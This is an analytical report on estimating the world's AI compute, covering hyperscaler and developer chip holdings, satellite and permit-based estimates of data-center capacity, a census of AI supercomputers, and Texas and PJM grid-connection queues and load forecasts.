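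Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers. It reports that about half of its data center revenue comes from a few large ones, but the group it counts has changed. For most of 2025 it gave the share of "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter to January 2026 it gave the share of "hyperscalers", which also includes Meta. Both shares were around 50%, but Meta accounts for about 13%, so the other four companies' share had fallen.

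Financial analysts estimate the split within the group. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, or about 21% of data center revenue. The research firm Omdia reached a similar ratio by counting chips. Epoch AI adjusted these estimates to get shares for most of 2025 of about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

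Shares of revenue aren't quite shares of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the correction is

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, so they get about 6% more chips than their spending suggests. With a 5% discount, they get about 3% more.

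Capex gives a partial check on estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. Meta's share was 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there, the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which seems unlikely for a company spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to 13%. But when Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both about 15% below the shares it chose. The results are fairly close, and Epoch AI considers the two approaches consistent, but the direct estimate doesn't support raising Meta's share.

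Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google's total at about 5 million H100e (90% interval 4.3 to 5.9 million), Microsoft's at just under 3.5 million, Amazon's at about 2.5 million, Meta's at 2.3 million (1.9 to 2.8 million) and Oracle's at just over 1 million.

The ranking of two companies can be reliable even when their intervals overlap. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated the number of Nvidia chips at both Microsoft and Meta, and Microsoft would still be ahead. The comparison between Google and Microsoft is less certain, because most of Google's chips are TPUs and an error in the TPU count wouldn't affect Microsoft's estimate.

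Epoch AI can't fully break down who owns about a quarter of the computing power from Nvidia chips. Smaller cloud companies may hold most of that share.

### Assigning chips to users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the chips used by five American developers, regardless of who owns them. The last column below divides each median by 16 million H100e, the total running worldwide assuming chips took one quarter to install.

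| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figure | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Assumed share of Google's fleet | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo about its power | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Assumed share of Meta's fleet | 6% |
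| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Sites and company filings | 4% |

Together they had about 38% of the running chips. If installation took two quarters, the world total would be 12 million and their share could approach half, although the estimates for DeepMind and Meta would fall too.

Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's computing power starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were running. Alphabet's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, for serving its Gemini models to businesses, and 57% of the other half. This gives DeepMind 46% of the running compute, or just under 1.6 million H100e.

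The 35% and 57% are largely guesses. Even the split between cloud and other uses is unclear, because Alphabet didn't say whether it was measuring power, money or computing capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training takes 40% of Google's compute. If that is right and another 50% goes to the cloud, only 10% would remain for consumer chatbots, search, advertising and everything else. Either the 40% or the 50% is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

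OpenAI and Anthropic have a different problem, because they rent nearly everything. Their chips appear in other companies' capex, the contracts for particular sites are often secret, and neither developer had to publish accounts for 2025. Leaked spending figures offer another route:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100e per hour, that would be enough to rent about 209,000 H100e. The interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000, partly because prices vary by contract.

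For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million derived from its power figure. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, which is 32% more than the power method's 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it doesn't require converting a year's spending into a rate on a single day.

The evidence on Anthropic's computing power conflicts. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but according to OpenAI's memo, it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. If compute were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval. That is probably too low, because the two Project Rainier campuses held about 670,000, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs. Spending may understate Anthropic's compute because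 Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent, or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

There is also no agreed rule for which chips count as a developer's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Anthropic pays for the chips that run these models, so Epoch AI counts them, and they make up about 10% of Anthropic's total. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI didn't pay for, and Epoch AI probably excludes those chips. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%.

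### Announcements and accounts

Filings can show how much of an announced deal has started. CoreWeave announced that Meta would pay it $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported $2 billion of revenue and only two customers that each accounted for more than 10% of it, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the deal's average rate, so it was too early to count the whole deal toward Meta's computing power.

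Spending figures in press reports can also be inconsistent with chip prices. One 2025 report put Oracle's spending on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at $40 billion. Epoch AI points out that racks of these chips usually cost less than $50,000 per GPU, so the chips should have cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may include buildings or a later expansion. Oracle hadn't finished installing the 400,000 chips by April 2026.

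Even when a project is real, an announced gigawatt is ambiguous because it can mean IT power or total facility power. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, while a gigawatt of total facility power typically costs $30 billion. Counts of buildings are even less informative. Microsoft told investors that it had added 88 data centers in the year to June 2026, but that count doesn't show how large they are or how many hold AI chips.

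Contract prices may be the most useful part of recent announcements. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month to rent 110,000 GPUs, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour if they are Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's estimate for long contracts in 2025 was $1.20 to $1.50. Estimating Google's rented computing power from its payments, using the midpoint of that range, would give more than 900,000 H100e, over three times what it is renting.

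In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI expects this to more than triple OpenAI's computing power, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. That is plausible if most of the money goes to contracts signed at the old prices, but the same money would buy much less new capacity at SpaceX's higher price.

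## Data centers seen from satellites and in permits

Company accounts show what hyperscalers spend on data centers, but not where the buildings are or how much power each one can supply. Satellite images help with both, because a large AI data center gives off so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to sit outdoors. Epoch AI combines these images with permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of individual sites. In late November 2026, it listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

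### Finding a site

Most searches begin with text rather than satellite images. Epoch AI looks through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases for signs of new data centers. In one case it knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. The team scanned satellite images of the county for large areas of cleared land, then matched the buildings it found to a known Amazon site in Indiana.

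Without a lead like that, data centers are hard to find in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that their main halls may look too generic to identify. Like many warehouses, they are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. A building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

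Epoch AI looks for cooling units, backup generators and a substation around the data center building. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top. Backup generators are plain rectangles in regular rows, without fans. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a grey concrete lot with transformers and cables, though in China and the Gulf it may be inside its own building.

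Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 m across, which is enough to see when a builder clears land or finishes a roof. Identifying equipment takes pixels of 50 cm or less, and counting the small fans on a chiller takes about 30 cm. A recent image that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts therefore use free images for much of the construction timeline and buy sharper ones to count equipment.

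### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team focuses on cooling because it often has little direct information about power. The cooling model estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI fitted the model to specifications for hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then give the power:

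IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the servers, such as power supplies and lighting. It lies between 1 and the peak PUE, which Epoch AI normally takes to be 1.2 at hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 elsewhere.

One building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists their nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat:

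144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. But the convention assumes that a tower cools the water by about 10°F (5.6°C). If the towers cooled it by 15°F, the same flow would carry away 50% more heat. The match is good evidence that the model's estimate of the towers' size is correct, but it doesn't establish how much heat they remove in practice.

The next step, estimating IT power from cooling, works less well at Omaha. With a peak PUE of 1.2, cooling of 210.5 MW implies 175 to 210 MW of IT power for that one building. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the whole campus at 158 MW in May 2026, when a third building was nearly complete. By September, Epoch AI had raised the total to 237 MW, and it projects 395 MW for 2028. These totals are consistent with two, three and five buildings of 79 MW each.

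Applying the published formula to the seven towers gives more than twice Epoch AI's own estimate of 79 MW. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, or Epoch AI may have given more weight to other evidence, such as the regulatory filings it also lists among its sources for the campus.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts IT power into chips with another formula:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

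The server overhead covers the other parts of the server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the server, such as network switches. At about 1,454 watts per H100, 100 MW can support about 69,000 H100s.

For chips that Nvidia didn't design, Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74 for both overheads. Its *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 TPU v7 chips at a 210 MW site called Anthropic Lake Mariner, or 1,672 watts per chip. At that rate, a 79 MW building in Omaha could hold about 47,000 of them, or 110,000 H100e. But Epoch AI's estimate for the campus rose by 91,000 H100e between May and September, which suggests that Epoch AI assumed some older TPUs as well.

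Epoch AI usually has to guess the chip type. It bases the guess on which chips the owner was probably buying at the time, and assumes that they started running one quarter after they were sold. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln* describe two other campuses in Nebraska, and comparing them with Omaha shows how much the estimates depend on this guess.

| Google campus | IT power | Estimated H100e | H100e per MW | TPU generations assumed |
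|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion | 237 MW | 101,000 | 426 | v4, v5e, v5p |
| Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 |
| Lincoln | 141 MW | 198,000 | 1,404 | v6e, v7 |

The Omaha and Papillion data centers have the same power, but Omaha has almost twice the computing capacity. Lincoln has as much computing capacity as Omaha with 60% of the power. If Google replaced Papillion's old chips with new ones without changing the cooling, the site's computing capacity could triple and the building would look the same from above.

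Assuming the wrong chips can cause a large error in a site's estimated computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while lowering its estimate of the site's electrical power by only 1%. It had assumed that the site held only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In the new estimate, most of the chips are a mix of other Ascend models and Nvidia's H20, which has little computing power for the electricity it uses.

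According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Nebraska and Wuhu examples support them on chip type. They were too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling, where outsiders can now estimate capacity accurately enough to be useful.

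The chip-type guess also complicates comparisons between datasets. Epoch AI bases its chip ownership figures for SpaceXAI on its data center estimates, and its figures for Amazon partly on them. It avoids using these ownership figures in the data center estimates, but agreement between the two datasets is still weak evidence that the figures for either company are accurate.

### What a permit proves

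Local governments require permits for many parts of a data center, and many publish the applications online. These applications are among the best sources on future plans, because a company often has to describe buildings and machinery before it puts them in place.

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for diesel generators | Number and size of the planned backup generators | How much of the site they can support |
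| Air permit for gas turbines | Planned generating capacity on the site | When the turbines will run, and how much of their power will reach servers |
| Building permit and blueprints | Address, and often the owner and number of buildings | Type and number of chips |
| Permit with cooling specifications | Nominal size of the cooling system | How hard the owner will run it |
| Completion filing for a building | End of the main construction work | When servers will be installed and running |

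Owners often install enough backup generators to run a whole data center, so generator capacity can be used to estimate total facility power. Suppose an air permit covers 100 generators of 3 MW each. If they back up the whole site, total facility power is 300 MW, and IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4 is 214 MW. If they back up only half the site, the figures are 600 MW and 429 MW. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. One possible reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after an outage. An estimate based on generators is therefore often closer to a minimum.

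Estimating a data center's IT power from a gas turbine permit requires assumptions about how the turbines will be used. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and energy projects, found that the developer Crusoe applied in January 2026 to build a 933 MW gas plant at its Goodnight campus in Texas. If the plant supplied all of the campus's power, it could support 666 to 778 MW of IT power, depending on the peak PUE. But Crusoe might keep some turbines in reserve, add grid power or never build the full plant.

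Companies can also build more than their permits allow. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. An estimate of on-site power based on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines. The company removed turbines after public complaints and got approval for 15 permanent ones in July. A satellite image from October showed 12.

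Utilities sometimes publish the power capacity directly. Memphis's utility marked a planned 150 MW substation for Colossus 1 on a satellite image. A third substation on the site was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's later statements matched that estimate. The method worked because the capacity of a nearby substation was already known.

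Commercial trackers use the same kinds of records. Cleanview's *Data centers in Nebraska* lists Google's Omaha and Papillion campuses at 200 to 999 MW each and its Lincoln campus at under 200 MW. Epoch AI's estimates fall inside all three ranges, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because the ranges are so wide. Cleanview provides the exact figures only to paying customers.

### Whether the servers are running

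A finished building may be empty, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to check whether cooling fans are spinning at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color and leaves a colored smear in the image. In March 2026, one building seemed to have water vapor above its cooling towers. Another had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't yet count it as fully operational. By May, images showed smears on its fans and cars parked outside, and Epoch AI added it to the total.

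Moving fans show that something inside needs cooling, but not how full the building is. To estimate that, Epoch AI applies the reported rack occupancy for the wider Horinger area, about 76%, to each building. In the United States it sometimes uses drones, which can take thermal images as well as video. Thermal satellites may eventually provide some of the same information. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can make out heat sources about 3.5 m across.

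Company announcements are a risky substitute for satellite images and permits. The data center company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a satellite image from the day before supports this. In April 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and that steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule still slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an initial phase in December 2026.

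Images can also make a site look further along than it is. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, reached 600 MW of total facility power on 1 April 2026. Three weeks later, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only about 300 MW was running. Epoch AI then moved its estimated date for 600 MW to late May, and its estimate for the last two of the eight buildings from July to November.

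The listed IT power at Abilene then rose from 421 to 618 MW on 28 October, and to 824 MW on 1 November. Epoch AI labelled the first change a revision and the second construction progress. Its timelines contain both observations and estimates, so the second change may only mean that the forecast date for the last two buildings had arrived. Oracle didn't install 400 MW of servers in five days, so anyone measuring growth from these figures should check whether each date reflects an observation, an estimate or a revision.

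### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that the true capacity of a cooling unit could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. In practice the errors seem smaller. The model was nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's result was 77% to 118% of that value.

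That range overstates the model's reliability, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was larger before the adjustment. A better guide is Epoch AI's judgement that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. Errors at different sites should partly cancel in a total, but not if they come from a shared assumption such as the cooling overhead.

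The evidence for the Abilene data center is unusually good. Epoch AI found six estimates of total facility power per building, based on reported figures and on its own models of cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, with the highest 37% above the lowest. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy, which comes to almost 1.2 GW for eight buildings.

Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for the same fan area. The resulting estimate of 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, which revealed the mistake, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

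The model cannot be used for some buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard design is one example, although it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Estimates for these buildings need other evidence, such as the company schedule that misled Epoch AI about Trainium2.

Even good images may not show which buildings are for AI. Epoch AI had counted five existing data centers and a large tent as part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. In April 2026, it removed them after an industry expert explained that the AI chips were elsewhere and that the tent wasn't for AI. This cut its estimate of the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1 million H100 equivalents.

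Forecasts have been less accurate than estimates of current capacity. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that five American sites would probably pass 1 GW of total facility power during 2026. A year later, Epoch AI's figures put Amazon's New Carlisle campus and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 above 1 GW. Abilene seems to have passed 1 GW in November, four months late. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, had 636 MW of IT power, or at most about 890 MW of total facility power. Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, so it had less than 473 MW of IT power, although it was forecast to pass 1 GW of total facility power in May.

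Sites at an earlier stage are harder to assess because plans can change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists seven American sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 GW, but only Abilene had any capacity running. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion there, so even a site under construction may end up smaller than planned.

### How much of the world the map covers

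At its launch in November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimated this was about 15% of all the AI computing power chipmakers had delivered. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, coverage reached 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. On 3 December it was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

Part of the increase arises because the first figure is a share of delivered chips, while the December figure is a share of chips in operation, a smaller total. If 80% of delivered chips were running in late 2025, as Epoch AI's one-quarter delay implies, the original 15% would have been about 19% of operating chips. Coverage still more than doubled while the world total was growing quickly.

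The wide interval makes it hard to estimate the worldwide total from the map. Every 100,000 H100e on the map would correspond to about 217,000 worldwide at the central estimate, but the interval runs from 127,000 to 333,000. The calculation is also circular, because Epoch AI gets the coverage percentage by comparing the map with its estimate of chip sales. Dividing the map's total by that percentage gives back the sales-based estimate.

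Epoch AI looks mainly for the largest data centers and, with some exceptions, excludes those that opened before 2024, so the missing sites tend to be smaller or older. Many sites below 100 MW could together hold a lot of computing power. Most of the covered sites are in the United States, though Epoch AI accepts smaller ones elsewhere to improve geographic balance. A simple count of sites by country would therefore partly reflect where Epoch AI has looked.

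### A census of announced supercomputers

Before Epoch AI began using satellite images, it helped build a census of AI supercomputers from published reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, covers over 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. The census includes only systems that, when they started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. The researchers tried to count all the chips on one campus as a single system.

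The researchers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in successive 12-day periods. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, and a language model extracted names and chip counts from them. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 possible systems to check by hand. They also added entries from other datasets, including the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

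The census works in the opposite direction from the satellite method, because it starts with chips and calculates power:

total facility power = chip power × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the rest of the server and other IT hardware. For the 200,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 in March 2025, with 700 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.10, the formula gives 313 MW, close to the published 300 MW. For systems whose owners reported a power figure, the calculated and reported values had a correlation of 0.97, so the formula ranks systems well, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were 30% too large.

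Pilz and his colleagues estimate that the census covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage depends heavily on whether companies had a reason to publish. The census includes 20–37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit from publicising successful projects, while Google used its TPUs in its own data centers and had little reason to describe more than a few of them. By company, coverage was 43% for Meta, about 5% for Google and zero for Apple.

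This bias badly distorts some of the results. TPUs make up about 8% of the chips in the researchers' comparison of the census with production, but their real share was between 31% and 42%, according to the public production estimates the researchers used. The researchers consider the overall distribution broadly representative. That may be true for countries, since coverage of China was also between 10% and 20%, but it can't be true for chip types or companies.

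The estimate that companies owned 80% of the computing power in 2025 may be too low for a similar reason. Governments and universities often publish details of their machines, while hyperscalers may announce only their largest. The census's dates are also biased, because it usually records when someone first reported a system, which the researchers expect to be a few weeks to a few months after it started running.

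Missing machines should distort the growth rate of the leading systems less, because companies are keener to announce record-breaking machines. In the census, the performance of the ten leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. From satellite-based data, *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the largest site's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2024, doubling every seven months. That trend rests on only ten past observations, and the paper estimates that 80% of them are accurate to within a factor of 1.3 on computing power and three months on date. The difference between the two growth rates may reflect a real acceleration, but the datasets also use different number formats and definitions of a site. The census also probably misses some leading machines, since it had a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest known training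 runs.

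## Grid queues, load forecasts and electricity statistics

Developers have to arrange a data center's electricity supply early, so grid companies often learn of the project before any construction is visible in photographs. An interconnection queue lists projects whose developers have asked a grid operator or utility for a connection. A load forecast is a planner's estimate of future electricity demand, based partly on these requests. Consumption statistics cover the electricity used by data centers that are already running.

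Data center power requests, demand forecasts and estimates of actual use differ enormously. In summer 2026, requests in Texas alone totaled roughly 427 GW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's latest forecast has US summer peak demand growing by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). The International Energy Agency estimates that all the world's data centers drew about 55 GW on average in 2025.

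### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main grid and manages its queue of connection requests. By late July 2026, large users had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Roughly 90% of the requests came from data centers. If data centers also accounted for 90% of the requested power, they were asking for about 427 GW. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, building all of it for AI would cost nearly $13 trillion.

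Filing a request costs little by comparison. A report quoted by the trade publication RTO Insider describes filing several requests as a "low barrier, low cost, low risk strategy" for finding power. The same report quotes a former senior director at Google, who thought there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centers built. This estimate is one person's impression and is based on the number of requests, not their gigawatts, so it can't be used to convert the Texas queue into a forecast.

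On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue. ERCOT then delayed Batch Zero, its first study of large users as a group, as Walton reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026). ERCOT also stopped letting new data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more switch on. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers.

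The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. It also corrects a widely shared story that Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 projects, since that figure counted requests in the queue. The audit was unfinished, and ERCOT's two reports are due on 10 December.

Until then, ERCOT's preliminary sorting from September is the best guide to how many requests it takes seriously. ERCOT calls the top tier of projects "base load", which here does not have its usual meaning of steady demand.

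| ERCOT's sorting | Projects | Power requested | Share of power | Average request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 GW | 13% | 325 MW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 GW | 26% | 809 MW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 61% | 810 MW |

The top tier has 28% of the projects but 13% of the power, because its projects are much smaller on average. Applying the share of accepted projects to the total power would therefore give about twice the correct figure.

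The three rows total 735 projects and 496.5 GW, more power than the August queue but less than half as many projects. ERCOT must have sorted a different list, so dividing 66.4 GW by 474 GW mixes two sets of data. The figures were also still changing. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gave 191.8 GW for the two accepted tiers, compared with 194.3 GW here, and quoted an ERCOT official who expected changes because developers were disputing the results.

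Even the base load tier isn't a forecast of what developers will build. ERCOT placed projects there conditionally, and Batch Zero projects have to prove they are ready, for example with a lease or deed and permits. ERCOT then has to study how much power the grid can deliver to each one. Excluded projects may still be built, since Batch Zero is only the first group study.

A standard contract proposed in November could make spare requests more expensive. Large users would pay the full cost of their connection facilities, and their minimum bills would depend on the peak demand in their contracts. A developer that signed for 1,000 MW and used 400 MW would pay for some of the unused 600 MW. The state was still taking comments in December, so the proposal had no effect on the 474 GW.

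Officials warned in August that the pause on connections could also affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

### How PJM turns requests into a forecast

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in a region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes the data center cluster in northern Virginia. It has no queue for large users, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Each year, utilities tell PJM how much demand they expect data centers and other large users to add, and PJM decides how much of it to include in its load forecast.

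The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, complained that the utilities' standards for including a project varied widely. It also found that their combined requests for the 2026 forecast were far above national forecasts of data center growth.

PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025) sets common rules. A project due within three years counts only if it has a firm commitment, which can be the customer's binding promise to build the site and pay for service or the utility's obligation to build the transmission equipment. A project due in three to eight years can count without either, but PJM counts only 50% of its expected demand unless the utility has evidence for another figure. If the utility gives no estimate of how long a data center will take to reach full demand, PJM assumes three years.

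A data center rarely uses all the capacity its developer requests. For the forecast published in January 2026, PJM assumed that data centers would use 70% of the requested capacity, except where a utility could support a different figure (Mooney, 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*). Epoch AI considers 60–80% typical.

The uncommitted requests were still implausibly large after these cuts. PJM compared them with projections from consultancies, newspapers and other sources, and judged that data centers in its region could grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. It then scaled down many of the uncommitted requests to fit. This probably makes the forecast more realistic, but the forecast is not a fully independent check on the consultancies' projections because it is partly based on them.

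Mills (2025), the chair of PJM's board, wrote that the forecast for large users ended up "significantly lower" than the utilities' submissions. PJM (2026) expects summer peak demand from all users to reach 222 GW in 2036, up 66 GW in ten years. Its forecast for 2028 was 4.4 GW (2.6%) lower than the one it made a year earlier. Part of that reduction comes from the stricter rules, and the rest from new assumptions about the economy and electric vehicles.

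Small changes in a demand forecast can greatly change how much power planners buy. In November 2026, Howland reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that a planned backstop purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts. A backstop purchase covers the gap between demand and supply, so a modest fall in expected demand can close most of it. A cut of up to 91% in the purchase therefore does not mean that expected data center demand fell by the same percentage.

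### One data center, three requests

PJM's 2025 rules, which the trade publication Power Magazine describes as a filter for speculative or duplicate requests, removed duplicates only indirectly. They included no question about duplicates, but a developer is unlikely to sign binding commitments for the same project with several utilities.

Suppose a developer wants to build one 600 MW data center and files requests with three utilities in PJM's region. The site would use 70% of its capacity, or 420 MW, and could reach that level by 2029. PJM's 2026 forecast generally counted uncommitted projects at 0% before 2030 and 50% afterwards. The table applies those rules and leaves out the further scaling to national projections.

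| What the developer has done | Requests added up | Forecast for 2029 | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed with three utilities | 1,800 MW | 0 | 630 MW |
| Signed with one, left the other requests open | 1,800 MW | 420 MW | 840 MW |
| Withdrawn the other two | 600 MW | 420 MW | 420 MW |

Adding up the requests gives three times the real project's capacity and more than four times its demand. The 2029 forecast works well because it counts a request only after the developer signs. The 2031 forecast is 50% too high at first, and the error grows when the developer signs, because the signed request then counts in full while the other two still count at half. If the developer builds nothing, the initial 2031 forecast is too high by its full 630 MW.

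A 50% discount therefore corrects poorly for duplicate requests. It would be about right if developers always filed two requests and built one site, but it reduces three requests by the same amount whether they come from one company or three.

In 2026, PJM began requiring utilities that submitted figures for its 2027 forecast to ask their large customers whether they were duplicating the request elsewhere. In principle this covers areas outside PJM too, so a developer choosing between Ohio and Texas should report both. The check depends on honest answers, and developers have a reason not to disclose their alternatives. PJM has also hired a consultant, Charles River Associates, to assess data center demand independently. The forecast that uses this information is due in January 2027.

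### Forecasts against meters

PJM now publishes a yearly comparison of forecast and actual demand from large users. According to Boyd (2026), *Data Center Accuracy Report*, utilities supply the actual figures, which may include some users other than data centers. PJM (2026) gives forecast and actual demand for four large utility areas in July 2025.

| Utility area | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Actual compared with forecast |
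|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +12% |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 MW | 623 MW | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 MW | 255 MW | −12% |
| All four | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | +8% |

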